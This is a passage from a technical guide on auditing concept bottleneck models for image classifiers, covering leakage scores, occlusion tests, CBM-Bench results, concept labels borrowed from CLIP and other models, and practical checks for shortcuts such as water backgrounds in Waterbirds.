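Here $w_k$ is the concept's weight vector, $g(x)$ is the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept. A long feature vector pushes many activations to their extremes at once. In a standard CBM, the lengths of the two vectors explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so that model got much of its class information from something other than the match between image and concept.

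Giving all concepts one shared set of features lowered both concept and species accuracy, so sharing features did not provide extra class information.

### Whether an activation responds to the part it names

With all these choices constrained, the 33-pixel version carried about as much class information as the true annotations do, 43% against 37.5%. This doesn't show that its activations were now grounded, since a similar amount of information could come from different evidence. Each activation comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check directly where the information came from.

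CUB marks the position of 15 body parts. For each concept that was present and the model detected, the test was whether the strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part. It was run on one version of the model trained on class-level labels and another trained on per-image labels.

| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
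| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head. All images of a species share the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its tail pattern, and the head is the most useful part for telling species apart. Per-image labels reduced the problem, but results for tails and legs were poor with both kinds of label.

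The same thing could easily happen with backgrounds. If a duck's legs are under water, the water is good evidence for the leg colour in its class-level label. Nobody in this audit tested that, because the 33-pixel models saw images cropped around the bird.

Occlusion works for any model, while checking positions only works for models that keep track of patches. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes, measured how far the concept's activation fell, and compared this with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

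| Measure | 33-pixel version | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after blurring the named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Excess over an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The activations run from −1 to 1 in the 33-pixel version and from 0 to 1 in the CEM, so the columns are not directly comparable. But the CEM column alone shows a problem. Blurring the part changed the predicted species almost one time in five, while the activation for that part barely changed. An auditor who blurred a bird's wing would see almost no change in the wing activations and might conclude that the wing was irrelevant. The auditor should also count changed predictions under the control blurs, because blurring any part of an image may change the prediction.

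The average fall of 0.437 in the 33-pixel column also needs care, because it combines a fall of 0.755 for head concepts with one of only 0.135 for the rest. This difference again suggests that the model uses the head as a proxy for other parts.

In 2021, Margeloiu published heat maps in which concepts such as wing pattern drew on the whole bird. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) built on this with a benchmark that scores whether concepts come from the right part, and proposed predicting them from specific parts of the feature map. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out parts of birds. In an ordinary CBM on CUB, a concept's activation changed by 0.113 on average when they covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when they covered an unrelated one. The figures were 0.053 and 0.052 for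 a label-free CBM, and 0.035 and 0.034 for a CEM.

The CEM's activations on CUB hardly changed, whether or not the part they described had disappeared. A well-grounded activation should change a lot when that part disappears and little otherwise, so the CUB results don't support Raman and colleagues' suggestion that the richer representations of CEMs may help with this problem.

The fault does not seem to be inherent in CBMs. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained ordinary CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the combinations varied from image to image, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive evidence on the right card. When each class of poker hand always contained the same three cards, most concepts drew on the wrong cards. The two, three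 and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart from the training data. The model trained on fixed hands still had slightly higher concept accuracy than the one trained on random cards, at 99.99% compared with 99.93%.

Accurate labels are not enough if the concepts always occur together. Raman and colleagues prove a related result, that a predictor can achieve low error on one concept using only other concepts that correlate strongly with it. An auditor who can influence how the dataset is labelled should ask for per-image labels, and for images in which some of the concepts appear without the others.

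### Measuring leakage

Probes measure how much class information the bottleneck holds in total. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced scores that locate leakage in individual concepts. Alshami and colleagues adopted one of them for CBM-Bench, a set of measures they published in November 2026 to test bottlenecks on more than accuracy. For concept *k*, with activation $c_k$, human label $c_k^*$ and class *y*, it is

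$$\mathrm{CTL}_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(c_k; y) - I(c_k^*; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. With 200 equally common species, $H(y)$ is about 7.6 bits. A label that splits the species in half provides one bit, or 13% of $H(y)$. If the activation provides two bits, because its exact value differs a little between species, the leakage for that concept is 0.13. CBM-Bench reports the average over all concepts.

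A low leakage score can also mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. An energy-based variant scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept activations don't explain how it reached the label. An auditor has to rule out such a bypass before relying on a low leakage score.

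The score also tends to be low for "hard" bottlenecks, which pass only yes-or-no values to the label predictor. On CUB, a class-level concept label already carries as much information about the class as any yes-or-no value with the same frequency can. An accurate hard activation can hardly carry more, so its leakage will be close to zero even if the activation responds entirely to the bird's head.

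Park also tests for leakage by shuffling the human concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so a model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, and any accuracy above that is leakage. Park's own latent-class model passed. The test shows whether a design can leak, but it requires training a second model and doesn't measure how much the deployed one leaks.

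### What CBM-Bench found

Alshami and colleagues tested three hard and three "soft" bottlenecks, all trained on human labels. Soft bottlenecks pass graded values or embeddings to the label predictor. Besides CUB, the researchers used PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two sets of photographs in which annotators have outlined parts of objects.

| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
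|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body", for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy, and the hard bottlenecks did roughly as well. The soft bottlenecks reached over 70%, with concept accuracy of 98% or more, so about 60 points of their accuracy came from information not described by the concept names. An auditor reading a soft bottleneck's weights on "quadruped head" would learn very little about why the model predicted one animal rather than another.

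Leakage scores are consistent with this. Hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage on any dataset, while soft ones leaked, and leaked more on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. Hard bottlenecks also scored higher on purity, which measures whether each human concept matches one activation clearly better than any other.

CBM-Bench measures localisation with a heat map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to an activation. If $A^+_k(x)_p$ is the positive contribution of pixel *p* and $M_k(x)_p$ is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside it, the score is the share of the evidence that falls inside:

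$$\mathrm{EPG}_k(x) = \frac{\sum_p M_k(x)_p\,A_k^+(x)_p}{\sum_p A_k^+(x)_p}$$

With Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps, the six models averaged 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. The differences between datasets partly reflect the size of the regions. A heat map spread evenly over the picture gets a score equal to the region's share of the area, and a car's side mirror fills 0.5% of a PartImageNet image on average, while a snake's body fills 24%. It would be fairer to compare each score with that baseline.

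The scores also depend heavily on how the heat map is made. Alshami and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other methods. On CUB, the ordinary CBM scored 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% with a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The minimal CBM came last of the six models with the first two methods and tied for first with the third. The average rank correlation between methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.16 on CUB, 0.62 on PartImageNet and 0.10 on Pascal-Part. One such score isn't enough to choose between two bottlenecks. Occlusion gives firmer evidence because it doesn't need a heat map.

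Replacing an attribute is an even stricter test. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They used 33 species that an existing classifier recognised perfectly in generated pictures, so artificial images alone should not confuse a model about the species. They also dropped any attribute that human checkers judged correct in fewer than 90% of the sampled images. In their example, a CBM shown the yellow-crowned jay predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown.

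Alshami and colleagues ran all six CUB models on these pictures. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of them, worse than guessing yes or no at random, and still predicted the old attribute in 39% to 50%. A model biased towards predicting "absent" would miss many new attributes even if it had memorised nothing, but it would also rarely predict the old ones. Making both errors is what one would expect from a model that recognises the species and predicts the attributes that species usually has.

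CBM-Bench also shows a limit of the previous section's method, deleting concepts. Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one after another, starting with the most influential, and averaged the accuracy over the deletions. On CUB the average was 0.47 for the CEM and between 0.07 and 0.11 for the other five models. The CEM spreads its evidence over many concepts, so deleting "lake" from such a model might change little even if the model relies on lakes.

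Bottlenecks that discover their own concepts have no human labels to compare with, so Alshami and colleagues checked whether the image regions behind each concept look alike. On a set of everyday photographs, the regions split into visually distinct groups for 62% of Discover-then-Name's concepts and 33% of those from CFM, a newer model whose sparse autoencoder arranges concepts from coarse to fine. A single name for a concept whose regions split this way will be wrong for some of its images.

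### When leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes that leakage is a fault. It argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to deploy. The PartImageNet result supports this argument, since few people would use a classifier with 10% accuracy, even if its reasons were clear.

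The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage. Let *X* be the image, *Y* the class and *C* the human concept labels. Each concept's representation $\hat C_k$ has a part $\bar C_k$ that changes when a person corrects the concept and a remainder $R_k$ that does not, and *R* stands for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign when

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; \bar C_k \mid R_k, \hat C_{-k}) \approx I(Y; C_k \mid C_{-k})$$

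where the subscript −*k* means every concept except *k*. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainder to hold whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts. The second, localisation, requires the information about each concept to stay in the part that a person can correct. This has nothing to do with locations in the image. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for mistakes the model makes when every concept has its true value.

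The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A CBM with little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations, trained with the new penalty, reached 73.3%. It predicted the 22 concepts almost as well as the first model and improved when given correct concept values. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the first model, about as many as matched between two training runs of the first model.

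In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) dispute that this makes corrections safe. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because the label predictor may have learned to combine a wrong concept value with the remainder. Suppose a model wrongly reports hooked beaks on certain gulls, and its unnamed activations compensate for the error. If a person corrects the beak, the compensation remains and shifts the prediction away from the right answer. Verghese and colleagues also found that the penalty reduces this harm when a person corrects every concept, but not reliably when they correct only a few, which is what people usually do. Adding a second penalty, for corrections that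 make the prediction worse, substantially reduced the harm.

The more basic problem for an audit is that the additional 26 points of accuracy come from information that the 22 concept labels don't contain. Listing the largest weights won't reveal this information, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If the model had been trained on Waterbirds with only feather and beak concepts, any information about "lake" would be in the unnamed activations. On CelebA, gender could enter the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. That is reasonable when defending CBMs as predictors, but an auditor is looking for shortcuts.

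If a strict bottleneck passes only 22 concept activations to the label predictor, those activations determine every prediction, including the mistakes. An auditor who has checked their grounding has therefore examined everything the label predictor uses. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, but in a strict bottleneck the missing concepts only prevent a full explanation of the classes themselves.

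An owner who needs the accuracy can still deploy the leaky model, as long as the audit treats the unnamed activations as unexamined. With a linear label predictor, the auditor can add up the contributions of the named and unnamed activations separately and report how often the unnamed ones decide the class. The auditor can also replace each unnamed activation with its average and measure accuracy again for each combination of bird and background. If accuracy improves for waterbirds on land, the unnamed activations probably contain a shortcut, and the next step is to look for it with the discovery methods described earlier.

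## Checking a bottleneck whose concept labels come from another dataset or model

Auditors can check a bottleneck on CUB because people labelled the dataset's concepts. An auditor given an existing classifier and its training photographs seldom has such labels, and making them is slow. Labelling twenty suspected concepts in the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would take nearly 96,000 yes-or-no judgements. Most auditors therefore either train the concept layer on a different dataset that people have already labelled, such as Broden, or use a vision-language model to label the task's own images.

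The concept layer then learns the errors in the labels from the other dataset or model. If CLIP gives high "webbed feet" scores to any bird on water, the layer learns to detect water under that name, and the auditor may miss a classifier's reliance on lakes. Conversely, if most of the other dataset's "forest" examples contain parrots, bright plumage may activate "forest", and the auditor will wrongly conclude that a sound classifier uses the background.

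Schmalwasser and colleagues (June 2026) call a concept layer faithful if its average error against the true concept labels, measured on the task's images, is as small as possible. This is a weaker requirement than grounding. On Waterbirds, a layer that detects webbed feet partly from the water could have a very low average error, because the two nearly always occur together. An auditor can use this test to reject a layer, but a layer that passes still needs the occlusion tests described earlier.

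### How meaningless concepts can give accurate predictions

As an earlier section explained, even random concepts can give accurate predictions. A small invented example shows how. Let a backbone produce two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let the original classifier's score be $2z_1 - z_2$. Someone now defines two "concepts" with arbitrary weights:

$$c_1 = 0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$$

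A label predictor that computes $0.4c_1 + 2.2c_2$ gives the original score on every image. If the two concepts are named "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", an auditor will conclude that the classifier depends mainly on feet.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the same thing works at full size, in four steps:

1. The backbone's features *a* usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. If they vary in *m* directions, then $a = Uz$, where *z* holds only *m* numbers and *U* is a fixed matrix.
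2. A random concept layer *P* turns the features into activations $c = Pa = PUz$.
3. With at least *m* random concepts, no information about *z* is lost, so $z = (PU)^{\dagger}c$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes the multiplication.
4. Multiplying *z* by *U* gives back the features, and the original classifier's weights *W* can then do their usual work.

The whole predictor is $W\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}c$, a single matrix applied to the activations, so a linear label predictor can learn it. If the features lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, the predictor has to be more flexible, but the number of random concepts required still grows in proportion to *m* and only with the logarithm of the number of features.

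Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random concept layers of increasing size and trained only the label predictor. As the layer grew, accuracy on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. They also trained a decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random activations, and its error fell steadily as the layer grew. Bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3 were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

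Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the non-linear concept layer that Tapli and colleagues tested avoids part of this problem. It reduces accuracy somewhat, even with relevant concepts. They recovered part of the lost accuracy by also training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier on the backbone's features. On ImageNet100, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% without a bottleneck. They caution that a predictor trained this way needs its own check for leakage.

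### When the concept images differ from the task images

A concept layer can perform very well on the images it was trained on but poorly on the images being audited. As an earlier section described, two labelled datasets gave almost unrelated vectors for the same concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound this drop in performance using a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that move between datasets.

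The reasoning compares the learned layer with an ideal one that does well on both sets of images. On the task images, the learned layer's error is at most its disagreement with the ideal layer plus the ideal layer's own error. That disagreement is at most the disagreement on the concept images plus whatever the change of images adds. On the concept images, the disagreement is at most the sum of the two layers' errors. Put together, this gives

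$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{concept}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

where *J* is the learned layer's average error on each set, *d* measures how far apart the two sets of images are, and λ is the ideal layer's error on both sets combined. The full version has one more term, which allows for the limited number of images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume a concept means the same thing in both datasets. That assumption is reasonable for "striped" but less safe for "water" if one dataset's annotators counted puddles and the other's counted only lakes and seas.

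The distance *d* can be estimated without any concept labels. The auditor trains a simple classifier on the backbone's features to tell concept images from task images. If it gets a share ε of held-out images wrong, then

$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

A classifier that does no better than guessing gives a distance of 0, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives 1.6. In the second case, the bound adds 0.8 to an error that cannot exceed 1, so it is nearly useless as a prediction. It is more useful for choosing between sources of concept images.

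On the synthetic data, the estimated distance correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error between datasets. On real photographs, the correlation was above 0.85, but that test compared only CUB and Broden and required matching concepts such as "bill" with "beak" and "upperparts" with "body".

In that test, Schmalwasser and colleagues imitated an auditor who has no labelled examples from the task by taking positive examples of each concept from one dataset and negative examples from the other. A layer can separate such examples by which dataset each photograph came from, without learning the concept. Auditors should take both kinds of example from the same source where they can.

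### Why random label errors cancel and systematic ones do not

Labelling the task's own images with a vision-language model avoids the need to use another dataset's images, but the labels may be wrong. Whether these errors matter depends on which images are mislabelled.

For one concept, let $c^*$ be the true label of an image, $\tilde c$ the borrowed label, $\hat c$ the layer's prediction and $f_j$ one of the backbone's features. With a linear concept layer and the standard losses, training on the borrowed labels stops when the average of $(\hat c - \tilde c)f_j$ is zero for every feature. To find out whether the layer is also the best one for the true labels, replace $\tilde c$ with $c^*$ and split the result:

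$$E[(\hat c - c^*)f_j] = \underbrace{E[(\hat c - \tilde c)f_j]}_{0} + E[(\tilde c - c^*)f_j]$$

The first term is zero because training has finished. The second depends only on the label errors. If the second term is also zero for every feature, the layer is as good as one trained on perfect labels. Otherwise, training on the true labels would change the weights.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. If 50 photographs show water and only 10 of those include a boat, the other 40 get a false "boat" label. These errors are all false positives on images where the water feature is high, and nothing else in the dataset offsets them, so the layer gives "boat" a large weight on water.

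Now suppose that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so that 75% of the images with a boat and 25% of the images without one are labeled "boat". A layer trained on these labels is less confident than it should be, but the boundary between boats and no boats stays roughly where it was, and more images improve the estimate of that boundary. With the systematic error, more images only strengthen the layer's association between water and the label "boat".

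### Results on Elements

Testing these predictions requires a dataset in which every concept label is known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of synthetic images whose objects each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task was to classify images of a single object into 36 classes, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

They tested every concept layer with two label predictors. One learned its weights from the layer's activations, as usual. The other used a fixed rule, the correct mapping from true concepts to classes, so it could not adapt to activations that represented something other than those concepts.

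| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one showing the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually distant images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
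| Task images labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not have revealed errors in the concepts. The layer trained on distant images was 98% accurate on those images and 77% accurate on the task, and with the fixed rule it classified only 21% of objects correctly. Random label noise did almost no harm, as the theory predicts. With labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, the fixed rule was barely better than guessing.

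Concept accuracy is not a reliable warning either. It was 70% in a row where the fixed rule almost always worked, and 85% in the row where it almost never did. In the 70% row, the learned concept directions were nearly the same as the correct ones, so the layer probably ranked images properly but set the threshold between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place. The 85% is explained by how rarely each concept occurs. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a layer that seldom reports a concept will usually be right. Grounding DINO did struggle to detect most of these concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% therefore shows how badly borrowed labels can fail without anyone noticing, but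 it is a poor guide to how the detector performs on photographs.

To find systematic errors directly, they correlated each concept's label errors with the backbone's features. Errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO had many statistically significant correlations, both on Elements and for the 50 CUB concepts they examined. Randomly flipped labels had few or none.

They also propose ranking labelling models by the average correlation, but this part of the method looks weak. Grounding DINO had the lowest average at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The fixed rule put the three in the opposite order. A correlation ignores the size of the errors, and these averages are very close, so an auditor should not choose a labeller this way.

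A faithful layer can also leak. The layer trained on task images with true labels made no concept errors, yet its trained predictor scored higher on one measure of leakage than those for the other three concept datasets. A layer that passes a faithfulness check therefore still needs the leakage tests in the previous section.

### Machine-made labels on other datasets

The quality of borrowed labels depends heavily on the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three models with the reference labels of three datasets. One of the datasets, Shapes3D, consists of computer-generated scenes with a single object. The table gives precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) and then recall (the share of true cases that it finds), both averaged over concepts.

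| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's figures on CUB look excellent, but they may be too good. CUB's usual class-level labels often differ from what a given photograph shows, so a detector using only the image should not agree with them this closely. If Debole and colleagues used class-level labels as their reference, information about the species may have helped the detector.

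De Santis and colleagues point to one way that could happen. VLG-CBM's detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's own class, so an image can be labeled positive for "curved beak" only if its class's list includes that concept. The label therefore partly indicates the class. A phrase with no visual meaning could also indicate the class if the detector occasionally drew a box for it.

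On these datasets too, a model can predict classes well with poor concepts. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained a label-free CBM to predict gender in CelebA from 39 other attributes. Its class score was 0.99 out of 1, slightly better than the 0.96 of a CBM trained on human concept labels. But the label-free model gave an image with a concept a higher activation for that concept than an image without it only 68% of the time, compared with 93% for the human-labelled model. On CUB, the label-free model's figure was 45%, which is worse than chance, yet the two models' class scores were 0.67 and 0.69.

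### Where CLIP-based concepts look in the image

Many bottlenecks get their labels or activations from CLIP, so it matters whether a high CLIP score means the concept is visible. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this with object parts, such as a bird's tail or a building's dome. For each part, they collected images of a class that normally has it, some with the part visible and some without, and images of a class that lacks it.

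| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The average CLIP score hardly changed when the part was absent, but fell clearly when the class changed. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in 40% of comparisons on MonumAI and ImageNet, and in 50% on CUB, which is the rate random scores would produce.

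Some of this may come from how the photographs were framed. The images without the part include many more close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues think raise the score. The test also covers only parts of objects, and CLIP may do better with "forest" or "beach", which fill much of a picture. Even so, a high activation for "webbed feet" in a CLIP-based bottleneck is better evidence that CLIP recognised a duck than that it detected the feet.

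Kazmierczak and colleagues also offer a partial repair called CHILI. The CLIP score is nearly a sum of contributions from each image patch and each attention head, a unit in CLIP that combines information from different patches. CHILI gives more weight to heads whose contributions fall inside regions that people have outlined for the concept, and keeps only that part of the score. The repaired score is higher for an image with the part than for one without it 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% for the unrepaired score. Bottlenecks built on the repaired score lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, the improvement is small, and the method needs outlined regions that most auditors don't have.

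### Checks an auditor can run

Four checks follow from this work. Two of them need no true concept labels at all.

| Check | True concept labels | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell concept images from task images | None | A simple classifier separates them easily |
| Replace the concepts with random ones | None | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Label a small sample by hand | Yes, for the suspected concepts | Errors gather in one class or background |
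| Apply a fixed rule | Only if nobody can write the rule | Accuracy collapses, but a trained predictor's does not |

If the concept images come from another dataset, the auditor can check how easy they are to tell apart from the task images. If they are easy to separate, the concept layer's accuracy on the concept images is weak evidence of its accuracy on the task images, and the auditor can look for closer concept images or hand-label more task images. The layer may still work, because the two sets may differ only in something harmless, such as image sharpness. If the sets are hard to separate, that is reassuring only if the concepts mean the same thing in both.

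**Random concepts.** A bottleneck built from random concepts needs the same number of concepts as the real one and the same limit on non-zero weights. Using random directions in feature space shows how much information a concept layer of that size passes on, regardless of the concept names, but it doesn't test the labelling. To test that, the auditor should put random words through the same labelling procedure as the real concepts, including any class lists. If the random words give nearly the same accuracy, the real bottleneck's accuracy is no evidence that its concept names are right, though they may be. Repeating the check with several random sets shows how much the result varies.

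A random sample of Waterbirds would contain hardly any waterbirds on land, so the auditor should choose a fixed number of images from each combination of class and background to label by hand. Fifty images with a concept and fifty without give a fair estimate of the layer's accuracy on that concept. If the layer is right on 80% of one set of fifty, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The auditor should report the two sets separately, because a layer that rarely predicts a rare concept can still have high overall accuracy.

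The pattern of errors matters more than their number. If "webbed feet" is active on most birds whose feet are under water and inactive on many whose feet are visible on land, the activation tracks the presence of water. On a small sample, it is better to test the errors against a few suspected properties, such as class and background, than against every backbone feature. With 2,048 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 100 correlations would look significant by chance.

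The same labels can also repair the layer. In a 2026 study, Debole and colleagues annotated 340 images per dataset, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. For each concept they fitted a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a new image's label from labelled images with similar features and reports how uncertain the prediction is. On Shapes3D with CLIP features, the concept score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for the best bottleneck that relied only on a vision-language model's labels. On CUB the score rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. With DINOv3 features, a linear probe trained on a similar amount of labelling did about as well on two of the four datasets. Labelling all 112 CUB concepts on 340 images would take about 38,000 judgements, but auditors can label only the concepts they suspect. They have to keep some labelled images out of the repair to test it.

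On Elements, the class definitions supply a fixed rule for predicting the class from the concepts. Few real tasks have such definitions. For example, no short list of visible features defines a waterbird. The auditor can instead fit a simple predictor to the hand-made concept labels, freeze it, and feed it the bottleneck's activations on other images. The auditor should compare the resulting accuracy with the same predictor's accuracy on true concept labels, which is far below 100% on a dataset like CUB.

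The auditor must first put the activations on the scale the rule uses, or a layer that ranks images correctly could fail because of a misplaced threshold. If the rule still fails, the auditor can replace one concept's activations with its true labels and run the rule again. A large improvement in the rule's performance suggests that concept is a source of the problem.

### The objection that a bottleneck hides its own biases

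In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a bottleneck's concept layer can itself learn spurious correlations, which makes its detection of concepts doubtful. They also object that a bottleneck reduces accuracy by restricting the classifier to a list of concepts.

Their alternative, BEE, looks for shortcuts in a classifier's weights. It puts a linear classifier on CLIP's features and starts each class's weights at CLIP's text vector for the class name. Training then moves the weights towards whatever else helps to predict the class. To name what they moved towards, BEE takes keywords from automatic captions of the training images, removes those related to a class and ranks the rest by how closely their text vectors match the trained weights. On ImageNet this linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues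 checked the link on generated pictures of a peafowl. The classifier recognised the bird in all 1,000 pictures that showed it alone. When they added firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of the pictures and classified 93.4% as fire trucks.

The complaint about accuracy is weak when the bottleneck only stands in for the original classifier, because that classifier stays in use. The complaint about hidden biases is correct for any audit that examines only weights and activations.

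BEE has the same problem, though, because it also relies on other models. Its candidate names come from a captioning model, and it ranks them using CLIP's similarity scores between words and images. If CLIP places "lake" close to gulls, weights that respond only to gulls may still match "lake". The firemen result is convincing because it was tested on pictures, and an auditor can test a bottleneck in the same way. Unlike an unnamed feature, a named activation comes with a prediction about which changes to a picture should move it, so an occlusion test can prove the name wrong.

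A check on borrowed concept labels should be independent of the dataset or model that supplied them. If CLIP supplied the labels, a similar model may repeat its mistakes, because both could have learned from web photographs in which ducks are usually on water. Human labels and edited images are safer checks. An audit will also miss a bias if nobody tests the affected concept, so an auditor with limited time should start with the concepts that make the classifier look sound.

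## Separating concepts the model uses from concepts that only co-occur

An accurately named concept can still mislead the audit if it only co-occurs with what the classifier uses. Suppose the "boat" activation responds only to boats, and photographs with boats tend to get high waterbird scores. The original classifier may be responding to the boats or only to the water around them, and this correlation can look the same either way. Painting out the boats would help distinguish the two, because the score would drop if the classifier responds to the boats and stay the same if it responds only to the water.

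If the classifier responds only to water, reporting boats as a shortcut is a false positive. Such errors have two common causes. First, a probe can find boats in a backbone's features even if the classifier never uses them, as the first section explained. Second, if boats usually appear with waterbirds in the audit set, the "boat" activation will correlate with the classifier's output there, whatever the classifier learned in training.

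A probe that classifies images accurately may not have found the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes on ResNet50 features for 148 objects from Broden. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, so the second "horse" probe had no horses among its positive examples. The second probes still classified 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary probes probably depend heavily on an object's surroundings too.

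### Why scoring one concept at a time fails

An invented example has two classifiers and an audit set in which "boat" and "water" have a correlation of 0.6. All the concepts are standardised, and "hooked beak" is unrelated to the other two.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score | water | 0.6 boat + 0.8 hooked beak |
| Share of the score's variance that boat explains alone | 0.36 | 0.36 |
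| Share that boat adds once water is known | 0 | 0.23 |

Boats score 0.36 for both classifiers when scored alone, although the first classifier ignores them. Collecting more images of the same kind would not help, because 0.36 is the correct value in both cases. The score depends on both what the classifier does and how often boats and water appear together in the audit set. If boats and water were unrelated in the audit set, the score would fall to zero for the first classifier and stay at 0.36 for the second.

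Scoring boats and water together distinguishes the two classifiers, but only because some photographs show one without the other. If the two always appeared together, like water and beach in the earlier example, no analysis of these photographs could show which one the classifier used.

### How ICON divides up a layer

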